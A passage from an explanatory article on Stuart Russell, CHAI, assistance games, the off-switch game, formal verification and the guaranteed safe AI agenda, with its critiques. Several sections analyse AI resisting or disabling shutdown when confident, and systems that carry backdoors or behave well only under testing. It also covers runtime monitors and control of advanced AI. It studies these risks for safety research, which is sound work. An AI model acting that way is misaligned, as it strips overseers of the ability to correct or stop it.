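# Stuart Russell, CHAI and guaranteed safe AI

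## Russell and CHAI's case for provable safety, up to 2023

Guaranteed safe (GS) AI is a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee that other people can check before the system runs. Each approach combines a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the outside world), a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier (which establishes how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model). The name comes from a May 2024 paper, but much of the reasoning is older. A good deal of it comes from Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the research centre he founded there.

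Russell wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI under his leadership. In slides for a Future of Life Institute (2017) workshop, Russell described the centre's purpose as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". He sometimes uses "provably" to refer to a theorem about an idealised game between a person and a machine, and sometimes to refer to a machine-checked proof about a particular piece of software.

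### The standard model

Russell starts by criticizing how his field defines success. AI took its idea of intelligence from economics and philosophy, and considers a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, such as checkmate or a destination on a map, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell calls this the "standard model" and points out that control theory, statistics and operations research work the same way.

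Outside board games, people can seldom state an objective completely and correctly. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell therefore expected the model to become steadily less tenable in practice. He calls this failure the King Midas problem. A vacuum robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up earns the most by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. His real-world example is social media. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told the US Senate that recommender systems which maximise clicks learn to change their users to make them more predictable. His evidence was theoretical analysis and simulation, and he said that the companies' secrecy had prevented large-scale experiments, so the claim remained a hypothesis about actual platforms.

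Greater capability makes a wrong objective more dangerous. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from interfering, because it can achieve almost no goal once it is switched off. As Russell put it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Large language models pose a further problem, which he thought was worse. Their developers train them to imitate human text, and they may absorb human goals that nobody chose or knows how to identify.

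### Assistance games

CHAI's alternative is the assistance game, a model in which a human and a machine share an objective that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) first published the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the paper's title, or CIRL for short, is the model's older name.

The game has two players, a human H and a robot R. It starts with a state of the world, s, and a reward parameter, θ, drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ, which stands for whatever the robot would need to know about the human's preferences. At every step, both players see the current state and choose actions, aᴴ and aᴿ. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ). Each player tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with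 later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Because the players share every reward, the robot has no interests separate from the human's and lacks only knowledge of θ.

The name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier technique that infers a person's reward function from behaviour. It assumes that the person acts as an expert would with nobody watching, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is not always the best way to play. In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, a human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that started with all values of θ equally likely and read this as an expert's choice would learn only that θ is below one half, and would make 90 staples, worth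 45.9. The human does better to teach the robot by making one of each, although the rules don't mention teaching. Her two items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The 2016 paper reduces solving these games to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of one agent that cannot fully observe the state. It shows that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its probabilities for θ. These problems are still hard to solve, but Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the complexity by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. The optimal pair of policies is the best the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand,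 which real users and robots do not do.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contains the result that people most often associate with this work. It uses a much smaller game to study when a machine would leave its own off switch alone. The robot can take an action immediately, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

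Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.8 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.2 to its being worth −20.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who always judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 8 − 12e |

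If the human judges perfectly, deferring is worth twice as much as acting at once, because the human blocks the action when it would be bad. The switch helps the robot only because a press carries information. If the switch tripped at random, as in a lightning strike, and the action went ahead with probability p, waiting would be worth 4p, which is never more than the 4 from acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to defer, Δ, as the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative. Their first theorem is that Δ is never negative when the human is rational. It equals the expected gain from the good cases or the expected loss from the bad ones, whichever is smaller. Here these are 8 and 4, so Δ is 4.

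The theorem depends on several assumptions. The human must know what the action is worth to her and must allow it whenever that value is not negative. The robot must have her utility as its actual goal, and must assign some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, or its incentive to defer to her shrinks to zero. Waiting for her decision carries no penalty, the game lasts a single round, and her decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, use those sources to learn about the objective, and decide for itself.

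Human error weakens the result quickly. In the table's last row, the robot prefers to defer only while 8 − 12e exceeds 4, which requires the human's error rate, e, to be below one third. A more confident robot stops deferring at a lower error rate. If it gives 0.99 to the good outcome, it gets 9.7 by acting and at most 9.9 by deferring, so an error rate of about 2 per cent is enough to stop it deferring. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is sound, but if it is misplaced, the human loses the ability to switch the robot off when it is needed. The paper leaves such errors in the robot's model to future work.

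If a robot's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives its incentive to defer to the human exactly as Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C). Here π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and good human judgement increase the incentive to defer, while a strong prior opinion reduces it. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

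A designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want is of little use to them, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can take. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and calls the original's assumptions about both typically unrealistic.

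### What "provably beneficial" means

In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), Russell proposed to define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and prove that the human is better off with the robot than without it. He would then gradually make the formal problem more realistic. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* sketches a more ambitious theorem, which says that a machine with specified components, connections and learning algorithms will very probably behave in a way that is nearly as good for humans as the best behaviour possible for any machine of equal capacity.

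A "provably beneficial" system is therefore one that provably leaves the human better off under stated assumptions. The 2016 theorems establish this for players in a game. They do not show how to tell whether a given neural network is playing that game, and a language model that has learned by imitation is not guaranteed to have the human's utility as its goal.

### Formal verification and seL4

Computer scientists have a separate tradition of proving properties of existing programs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or device, as modelled, meets its specification in every case. A routine that returns the larger of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. The proof needs a specification, though, and specifications are easy to get wrong. For example, requiring only that the result be at least as large as both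 inputs would allow a routine that always returns the largest number the computer can represent. The specification must also require that the result equal one of the inputs.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual setup for formal verification. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and returns "yes" or "no". A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property, and some tools supply a proof with a "yes". GS AI uses the same setup but extends the environment model to cover the relevant parts of the world.

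A formal proof is a series of small steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Finding a proof may take years of skilled work, but a short program called a proof checker can check it. Nobody has to trust whoever produced a proof in this form, called a proof certificate. This is attractive if the producer is a powerful AI system.

The best-known demonstration is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that its C code always behaves as an abstract specification prescribes. They first proved that a detailed executable design matched the specification, then that the C code matched the design. It follows that the kernel will never crash, enter an infinite loop or be compromised by a buffer overflow from a user's program. The team stated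 that these guarantees depend on the compiler, the 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code, the cache management and the hardware all being correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proofs to the binary code and to the enforcement of access control.

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and research that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. (The research group, Trustworthy Systems, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines and the whole effort, including design, at about 25 person-years.) Use and porting had turned up 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Adding one feature that touched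 less than 5 per cent of the code took about a person-year of new proof work, because it broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on. Klein and colleagues also conceded that a proof of this kind shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification.

Russell took an early interest in this work. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which he wrote with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, cites seL4 and proposes both building AI systems on verified software and verifying the designs of the AI systems themselves. They thought the second proposal was most plausible for systems made of separate modules, whose individual guarantees could be combined into a guarantee for the whole system. Deep learning has mostly moved towards single networks trained end to end instead.

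### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code uses the fact that checking a proof is easier than finding one to decide which software a computer should run. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) considered a computer that receives a program from a stranger. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may touch. A simple procedure uses the program and the policy to compute a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The supplier must prove the formula and send the proof with the program. The receiver recomputes the formula from the code it received, checks the proof against it, and then runs the program without further monitoring. If someone tampers with the program, the check usually fails, and any altered program that passes still obeys the policy.

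Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already tried this on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Each proof needed checking only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than filters produced by other safe methods. Generating the proofs was harder, and although Necula and Lee automated it for their filters, they did not expect full automation for programs in general. Their safety policy concerned reads and writes to memory, which is much narrower than a guarantee that a program will not harm anyone.

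### Seshia's verified AI

Sanjit Seshia, also at Berkeley, approached AI from the verification side, independently of CHAI's theory. He and his co-authors circulated their paper in 2016, and the computing magazine CACM published a revised version in July 2022. While CHAI studies what objective a machine should have, Seshia and his colleagues study how to verify a whole engineered system, such as a car, that contains learned parts. They doubt that anyone can write a specification for a neural network that recognises pedestrians, so they propose specifying the car's behaviour instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. The proof then depends on assumptions about traffic and other drivers, which the car should monitor as it drives. They presented the approach as a research agenda and reported that extracting assumptions a system can monitor had worked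 in simple cases.

### The Senate testimony of July 2023

Russell brought the two kinds of proof together at a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, published by the Judiciary Committee as *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). He took his general principle from aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where a product must meet stated safety criteria before going on sale. "It is for the provider to show that their systems meet these criteria," he wrote, and if a provider cannot, "so be it".

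Russell's immediate proposals were more modest than requiring proof of safety. He wanted a new federal agency, licences for providers, a register of systems, and removal from the market for any system that copies itself, breaks into other computers or defames real people. Providers would also need a demonstrably effective way to shut down a system and all its copies. Russell described these requirements as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and expected them to push developers to research how to make systems predictable.

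Proof came in as the long-term goal, and he named four lines of research towards it:

- systems that learn human preferences, including assistance games;
- "formal oracles", which can reason only in provably sound ways and so cannot give incorrect answers;
- "well-founded" AI, which builds on components with clear meanings, so that properties of the whole follow from properties of the parts;
- formal methods in general, whose overlap with AI research he called small and in need of considerable growth.

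Russell argued that governments could make provably safe and beneficial AI mandatory once it existed. In a footnote, he described assistance games as a general theoretical framework for such systems but acknowledged that the technology was far from ready to serve as a template for regulation.

None of this would stop someone from deliberately running an unsafe system, and Russell thought it essentially impossible to police the spread of software. Advanced chips are easier to control, because very few producers can make them, in plants that cost tens of billions of dollars. He suggested that hardware should check each program before running it. At first the check might only confirm a cryptographic signature from an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. In the more robust version, every program would come with its own proof of safety, an approach called proof-carrying code,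 for which he cited Necula. Computers would change from running anything not known to be malicious (type A) to running only programs known to be safe (type B). He called the change a huge lift for governments, industry and users, and noted that proof-carrying code was not yet widely adopted.

The harder obstacle is deciding what to prove. Necula's receivers could write down what they wanted from a packet filter because everything that mattered happened inside the computer's memory. The dangers that Russell described to the senators happen outside the computer, through people, markets and laboratories, so a proof about the program alone would not cover them. In the same testimony, he said that nobody yet knew how to write a useful safety criterion that would rule out exactly the systems that pose an existential risk.

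## The two papers that set out the agenda, 2023 and 2024

Six weeks after Russell's testimony, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof be extended beyond the computer to the equipment an AI system might use. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had already written with Russell about verified AI, and Steve Omohundro worked at Beneficial AI Research in California. They reasoned that an AI system's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, and that most harmful actions need equipment. If the equipment cannot operate without a proof of safety, the AI system does not have to be trustworthy.

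They called the paper a manifesto. It describes no working system, and they acknowledged that some of the components did not exist yet.

### Provably compliant hardware and contracts

Their basic unit is the provably compliant system, meaning any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. Their examples of provably compliant hardware include a lock that opens only for the right key, a plane that will not fly into a building, and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that will run only proof-carrying code. They wrote that the chip's rules would be like laws of physics to the software running on it.

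A provable contract is secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. The idea generalises the "smart contracts" used on blockchains, which are programs that complete a transaction only when coded conditions hold. A provable contract is supposed to make a breach physically impossible, whereas an ordinary contract relies on the threat of a lawsuit. Provable meta-contracts control how people create and change other contracts. One might fix the voting procedure for an amendment, and another might require every contract to obey local law. Tegmark and Omohundro imagined that a meta-contract at the top of the hierarchy would encode basic human values.

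They illustrated the scheme with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. The design software would not produce a molecule without a proof that it was safe for humans, and the DNA synthesiser and the drone's controls would each need their own proof before they would run. They wanted to protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the GPUs that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

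All of this depends on the hardware that checks the proofs, which an attacker could open or damage. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to chips that erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering. They noted that an attacker who cannot take over such a device may still be able to make it disable itself. They wrote that it was an open research problem to prove that a device would detect every physically possible attack.

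They also argued that researchers could leave the hardest specifications, such as "don't drive humanity extinct", until later and first prove that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That requirement is much easier to state, and proving it would already make AI systems harder to steal or misuse.

### Finding proofs and checking them

The plan needs an enormous number of proofs. Verifying the small seL4 kernel took years of skilled work, so Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do nearly all of the proving. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With two options for each symbol, a 40-symbol proof is one of about a trillion candidates. Splitting the problem into two independent halves of 20 symbols each reduces the search to about two million candidates. Good programmers already break up their reasoning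 like this, and Tegmark and Omohundro thought language models could learn to do the same.

Checking a proof takes little computation. The checker for Metamath, a public library of formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. People would therefore need to understand the specification and the checker, but not the proof or the AI system that found it. AI could write the code and the proof but would never write the checker.

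As evidence that AI would soon be good enough, they cited two results on Metamath theorems. An OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of them in 2020, and a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. They expected AI provers to improve enormously, and this has since happened. But people had already stated those theorems precisely, so the results provide little evidence about how hard it is to specify a safe drone.

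### Code extracted from neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, a prediction they called controversial. The inner workings of a language model looked far too messy to verify. They argued that neural networks owe their success to how well they learn. Training adjusts millions of numbers in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error, and no comparable method exists for searching through ordinary programs. But once training has found a good algorithm, they argued, conventional code could run it just as efficiently.

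Developers would therefore train a network, extract what it had learned, rewrite that as ordinary code and prove that the code met its specification. One way to extract and rewrite what the network has learned is to have the AI system write down its own methods as a program, much as a physicist turns an intuition about falling objects into equations. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that only an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across most intellectual work, might be able to do this, and by then it could be too late. The alternative is to have a second AI system study the inner workings of the first one's network. This extends mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned.

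They suggested a test in which a network is trained to sort lists using data from a known sorting program, and researchers then try to recover the program from the network. Recovering a sorting routine would still fall far short of recovering everything a language model knows.

### The "only path" argument

The paper's subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument has four premises:

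1. Gödel's completeness theorem says that any statement true in all models, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, has a proof.
2. Even the largest computers have a finite number of states. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and if it is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.
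4. A system could be safe without anyone having written out the proof. But an adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence, so the only absolutely trustworthy information comes from mathematical proof.

They conclude that humanity needs technology with explicit, machine-checked safety proofs, even at great expense and inconvenience. They also say that anyone who proposes a different approach should explain in detail how it guarantees success.

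### From Bletchley Park to the 2024 paper

In November 2023 the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Russell and Tegmark met two other researchers there working on similar ideas: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, and David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", of the UK research funding agency ARIA. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ben Goldhaber of the research organisation FAR AI recalled that the researchers realised at the summit how far their separate agendas had converged.

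FAR AI then brought together researchers who shared this aim in Berkeley on 19 April 2024. Its page for the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* describes the position paper that resulted. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) first appeared on 10 May. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse drafted it, and Russell was a core author. The acknowledgements credit the meeting of Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple at Bletchley. The 17 authors also included Tegmark, Omohundro and Seshia, so the paper brought together the people behind most of the work described so far.

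"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" was a position paper about a family of approaches. Nora Ammann, a co-author, told The Cognitive Revolution that the authors shared a high-level design but differed over how to implement it. The introduction lists Russell's work on provably beneficial AI among the family's central agendas.

### What makes a system guaranteed safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system as one that uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give a high-assurance, quantitative guarantee. They require the verifier to produce a proof certificate that others can audit. Developers who are unsure which world model or specification is right may use more than one.

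The world model is the main addition to proof-carrying code, because it lets a specification refer to what a system's outputs do outside the computer. The AI system may also have its own internal picture of the world, but the verifier does not have to use it. Ammann stressed in the interview that people should think of the world model as separate from the AI system.

The specification can be a reward function or a simple boundary that the system must not cross. It need not describe everything people value. For example, it might forbid the system to copy itself to other computers, communicate outside approved channels or gather certain kinds of information.

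This design is more flexible than the one Tegmark and Omohundro preferred because nobody has to understand a neural network or turn it into code. A developer could leave the network as it is and verify its proposed outputs before they take effect, but somebody must build a model of whatever those outputs could affect.

### Why not rely on tests?

Most developers test a model for unsafe behaviour, then train it to stop whatever they find. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot support a high-assurance guarantee, because nobody can try every input. Ammann gave two reasons to expect worse behaviour on untested inputs. A system might behave well during testing and badly afterwards, because it has a hidden backdoor or is actively concealing something. A powerful system may also change the world once people use it, creating situations that testers could not have sampled.

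Even without these problems, showing that failures are rare takes a great many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure, all under the same conditions as real use. Three million successes in one setting are weak evidence of how the system will behave in a different one, and weaker still if the system can tell when somebody is testing it.

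The authors' model for a better approach is civil engineering. According to Ammann, about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now calculate a bridge's chance of collapse under a stated load, because they have theories of materials and forces as well as experience of earlier bridges. Ammann and Goldhaber wanted to keep tests, which Goldhaber called very valuable, but they also wanted developers to make a positive case for safety, supported by theory. Russell had told the senators that makers of aircraft and medicines already have to make such a case.

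### Three scales

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component on a separate scale, from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. A system can therefore score well on one and badly on another, and even a perfect proof is a weak basis for trusting the system if the world model is poor.

At level 0 on the world-model scale, there is no explicit model, and any assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data and the design. Level 1 uses a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. By level 3, human experts have fully audited the model's account of causes and effects. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. At level 5 the guarantee holds in all possible worlds, so it needs no particular model. A claim such as "this program returns the larger of two numbers" can reach level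 5, but a claim about people's health cannot, because it depends on facts about human bodies.

The specification scale also starts with no explicit specification. At level 7, the top, it would completely encode what humans might want in every context. That would amount to solving the problem of human values, and Ammann explains in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that these approaches will often have a more limited aim, which is to specify the states of the world a system may or may not enter in a particular setting, without specifying the rest of human preferences.

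People can write such a specification by hand or learn one from human behaviour. For the second approach, the paper draws on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the older name for assistance games. The robot would infer θ, the human's hidden preferences, to describe what people find acceptable, and a separate verifier would check the system's plans against that description. If the evidence left several values of θ plausible, the verifier could require a plan to be acceptable under all of them. The inference would rely on CIRL's assumptions about how people behave, so if those were wrong, the verifier could produce a valid proof that a plan meets a mistaken specification.

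Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues also place existing research agendas on the scales, and Russell's provably beneficial AI appears on all three.

The verifier scale runs from no quantitative guarantee at level 0 to formal proof at the top, and the authors hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Such a guarantee has to limit the chance of failure for the particular system that is about to run. Testing covers only the cases somebody tried. A proof that a method will converge on the right answer, given enough data or computing time, is better, but it may leave the size of the current error unknown. A proof that the probability of failure is below a stated number provides the required limit. It doesn't have to show that the system will never fail, since a specification can permit a small risk.

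### A worked case

Suppose an AI system controls the pressure in a tank by adjusting a valve once a second. The following numbers are invented to show how the parts fit together.

The world model puts the chance that each adjustment causes a dangerous rise in pressure at between 0 and 1 in a million. It does not specify which values in that range are more likely. This is called Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which nobody can assign a single probability. The specification limits the chance of a dangerous rise over the whole deployment to 1 per cent.

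The verifier has to use the worst value in the range. The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the chances at each step, even if the failures are connected, so over n steps it is at most n × 0.000001.

| Length of deployment | Highest possible chance of failure | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps (17 minutes) | 0.1% | Yes |
| 10,000 steps (2 hours 47 minutes) | 1% | Yes |
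| 15,000 steps (4 hours 10 minutes) | 1.5% | No |
| 100,000 steps (28 hours) | 10% | No |

For 1,000 steps, the verifier can issue a certificate showing that the risk is at most 0.1 per cent. Anyone can check it by multiplying two numbers and confirming that the rule about sums applies. For 100,000 steps, it can certify only that the risk is at most 10 per cent, so the controller fails. Assuming the steps are independent would lower that figure only to about 9.5 per cent.

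The controller may be safe even if it fails verification. Its true failure rate might be zero, but the world model is too vague to rule out a rate that is too high. If engineers could justify lowering the top of the range to 1 in 10 million, the same controller would pass at 100,000 steps, with a maximum risk of exactly 1 per cent.

The 15,000-step case shows why the model's treatment of uncertainty matters. An engineer who assumed that every failure rate in the range was equally likely would use the average, one in two million, and calculate a total risk of 0.75 per cent. The controller would then pass, but only because of an assumption that nothing in the model supports. Requiring the guarantee to hold across the whole range avoids that assumption, but means rejecting some safe controllers.

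### Safeguards during deployment

A certificate for the tank holds only if the real failure rate lies inside the model's range, so the authors want operators to keep watching the system after the verifier has approved it. They propose a runtime monitor, which compares incoming measurements with what the world model allows. If the pressure changes in a way that is impossible under the model, the monitor shuts the AI system down or hands control to a simpler backup system that people already trust.

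A backup can also make the original proof easier. Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a more conservative backup. The verifier only has to show that, over a short period of at least two steps, the tank will stay in a condition from which the backup could return it to safety. It does not have to show that the advanced controller will keep the tank safe indefinitely. If the next two steps would take the tank out of that condition, the backup takes over after the first. This works only where a dependable backup exists. A valve can usually go to a safe position, but it is harder to say what the equivalent would be for a system that has already given someone bad advice.

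Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time. When the period ends, the system must pass verification again. If it doesn't, operations shut down or move to a safe mode. In the tank example, 10,000 steps would be the longest period that could pass. But ten such periods, each with a possible risk of 1 per cent, could add up to 10 per cent. Renewing the approval therefore reduces the total risk only if something improves in between, for example because new measurements narrow the model's range. Otherwise, whoever writes the specification has to decide whether the 1 per cent applies to each period or to the controller's whole working life.

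The authors present GS AI as one part of a portfolio of safety research. Ammann calls it an "anytime" portfolio, meaning that people should have the best safety methods feasible at each stage of AI development, even if the more ambitious ones are not ready.

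## Objections to world models and verifiers, and the replies

### The limits of the "only path" argument

Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which concerns formal models. For a finite model, the reasoning is correct. If a computer with finitely many states can't reach a forbidden state, a complete list of the states it can reach proves it. But the list may be far too long to write down. A system with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Much shorter proofs often exist, because well-designed systems have structure that a proof can use, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. A developer without a proof therefore can't conclude that the system has a flaw, since there may be a proof that nobody has found yet.

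The theorem also doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. For example, memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and in a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of cells often enough to flip bits in the neighbouring rows. Even with a valid proof that the program never writes to a protected part of memory, the data there can still change, because the proof assumed that memory changes only when a program writes to it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

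Omohundro raised Rowhammer himself, in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024). He thought a full solution would probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Developers could then prove which access patterns are dangerous and translate software into versions that avoid them. This could work for Rowhammer because engineers already know about it, but to rule out undiscovered effects, developers would have to prove that the chip model is a sound simplification of physics. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the errors in such simplifications as a key research challenge.

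In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson added that a proof about a design doesn't show that the buyer's machine matches it. Checking every wire might mean taking the machine apart, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Nora Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replied that cryptographic authentication could tie a certificate to a specific system. She agreed that this requires hardware nobody has tampered with, so it reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

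Dickson also accused advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe correctly objected that the 2024 paper allows specifications that contain probabilities. But Dickson's description fits some earlier rhetoric. Tegmark (2023), in a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, defined "provable" as harm being impossible according to the laws of physics. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argued that nobody can make advanced AI completely safe and that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. If he is right about both, a certificate that allows a 1 per cent risk is not enough. According to the 2024 paper, society should decide how much risk to accept, as it does for aircraft.

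Some people who are very worried about superintelligence also reject the "only path" argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer "No" in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They think a proof of safety is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the world works.

Even if these objections are right, a proof still removes many of the easiest attacks, because an attacker has to find something the model leaves out. That doesn't mean every approach without a proof will fail.

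### A world too complex to model

Dickson's main example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software verification would leave most of the risk in place.

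Ammann replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation, meaning that the model allows everything that could really happen, and perhaps some things that couldn't. It doesn't need complete measurements of the starting conditions, a requirement Dickson had considered another obstacle. As an example of a useful simplification, Ammann cited a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but Ammann noted that nobody has certified a limit on the simulator's error. The example therefore supports the claim that simple models can be useful, but not that engineers can prove them sound.

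The 2024 paper gives three replies to the complexity objection:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model produces a weaker guarantee.
- An AI system has to predict the world well to carry out a dangerous plan, so if such systems are possible, good enough world models should be possible too.
- Every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

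The argument from dangerous AI is the weakest of these. An attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong. A system can also predict the world without giving people a model they can read. The point about explicit assumptions is right and is a good reason to build world models, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

To show how model uncertainty affects a guarantee, the paper supposes that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If someone has proved that a system is safe according to the model, it will be safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. (For this multiplication to work, ε must limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far.)

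| Number of steps | Guarantee if ε is 1 in a million | Guarantee if ε is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 99% |

The formula is simple, but ε is hard to establish. Testing the model against reality has the same problem as testing an AI system. Confirming an error rate below one in 100 million would take about 300 million error-free trials. A capable AI system may also look for situations where the model is wrong, because a plan that exploits an error can pass verification. The error rate measured on ordinary cases would then be too low.

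Ammann limits the claim to areas that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics. She thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, but doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and turned down co-authorship of the 2024 paper. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, and to powerful general AI when they discuss why guarantees matter. He called the proposal "vaporware". Another commenter thought this was unfair, since the paper was less than a year old and funders were already supporting projects to test it. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about scope is harder to answer, because success with an electrical grid would be valuable but would provide little evidence about an AI system that advises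 millions of people.

### DNA synthesis as the hard case

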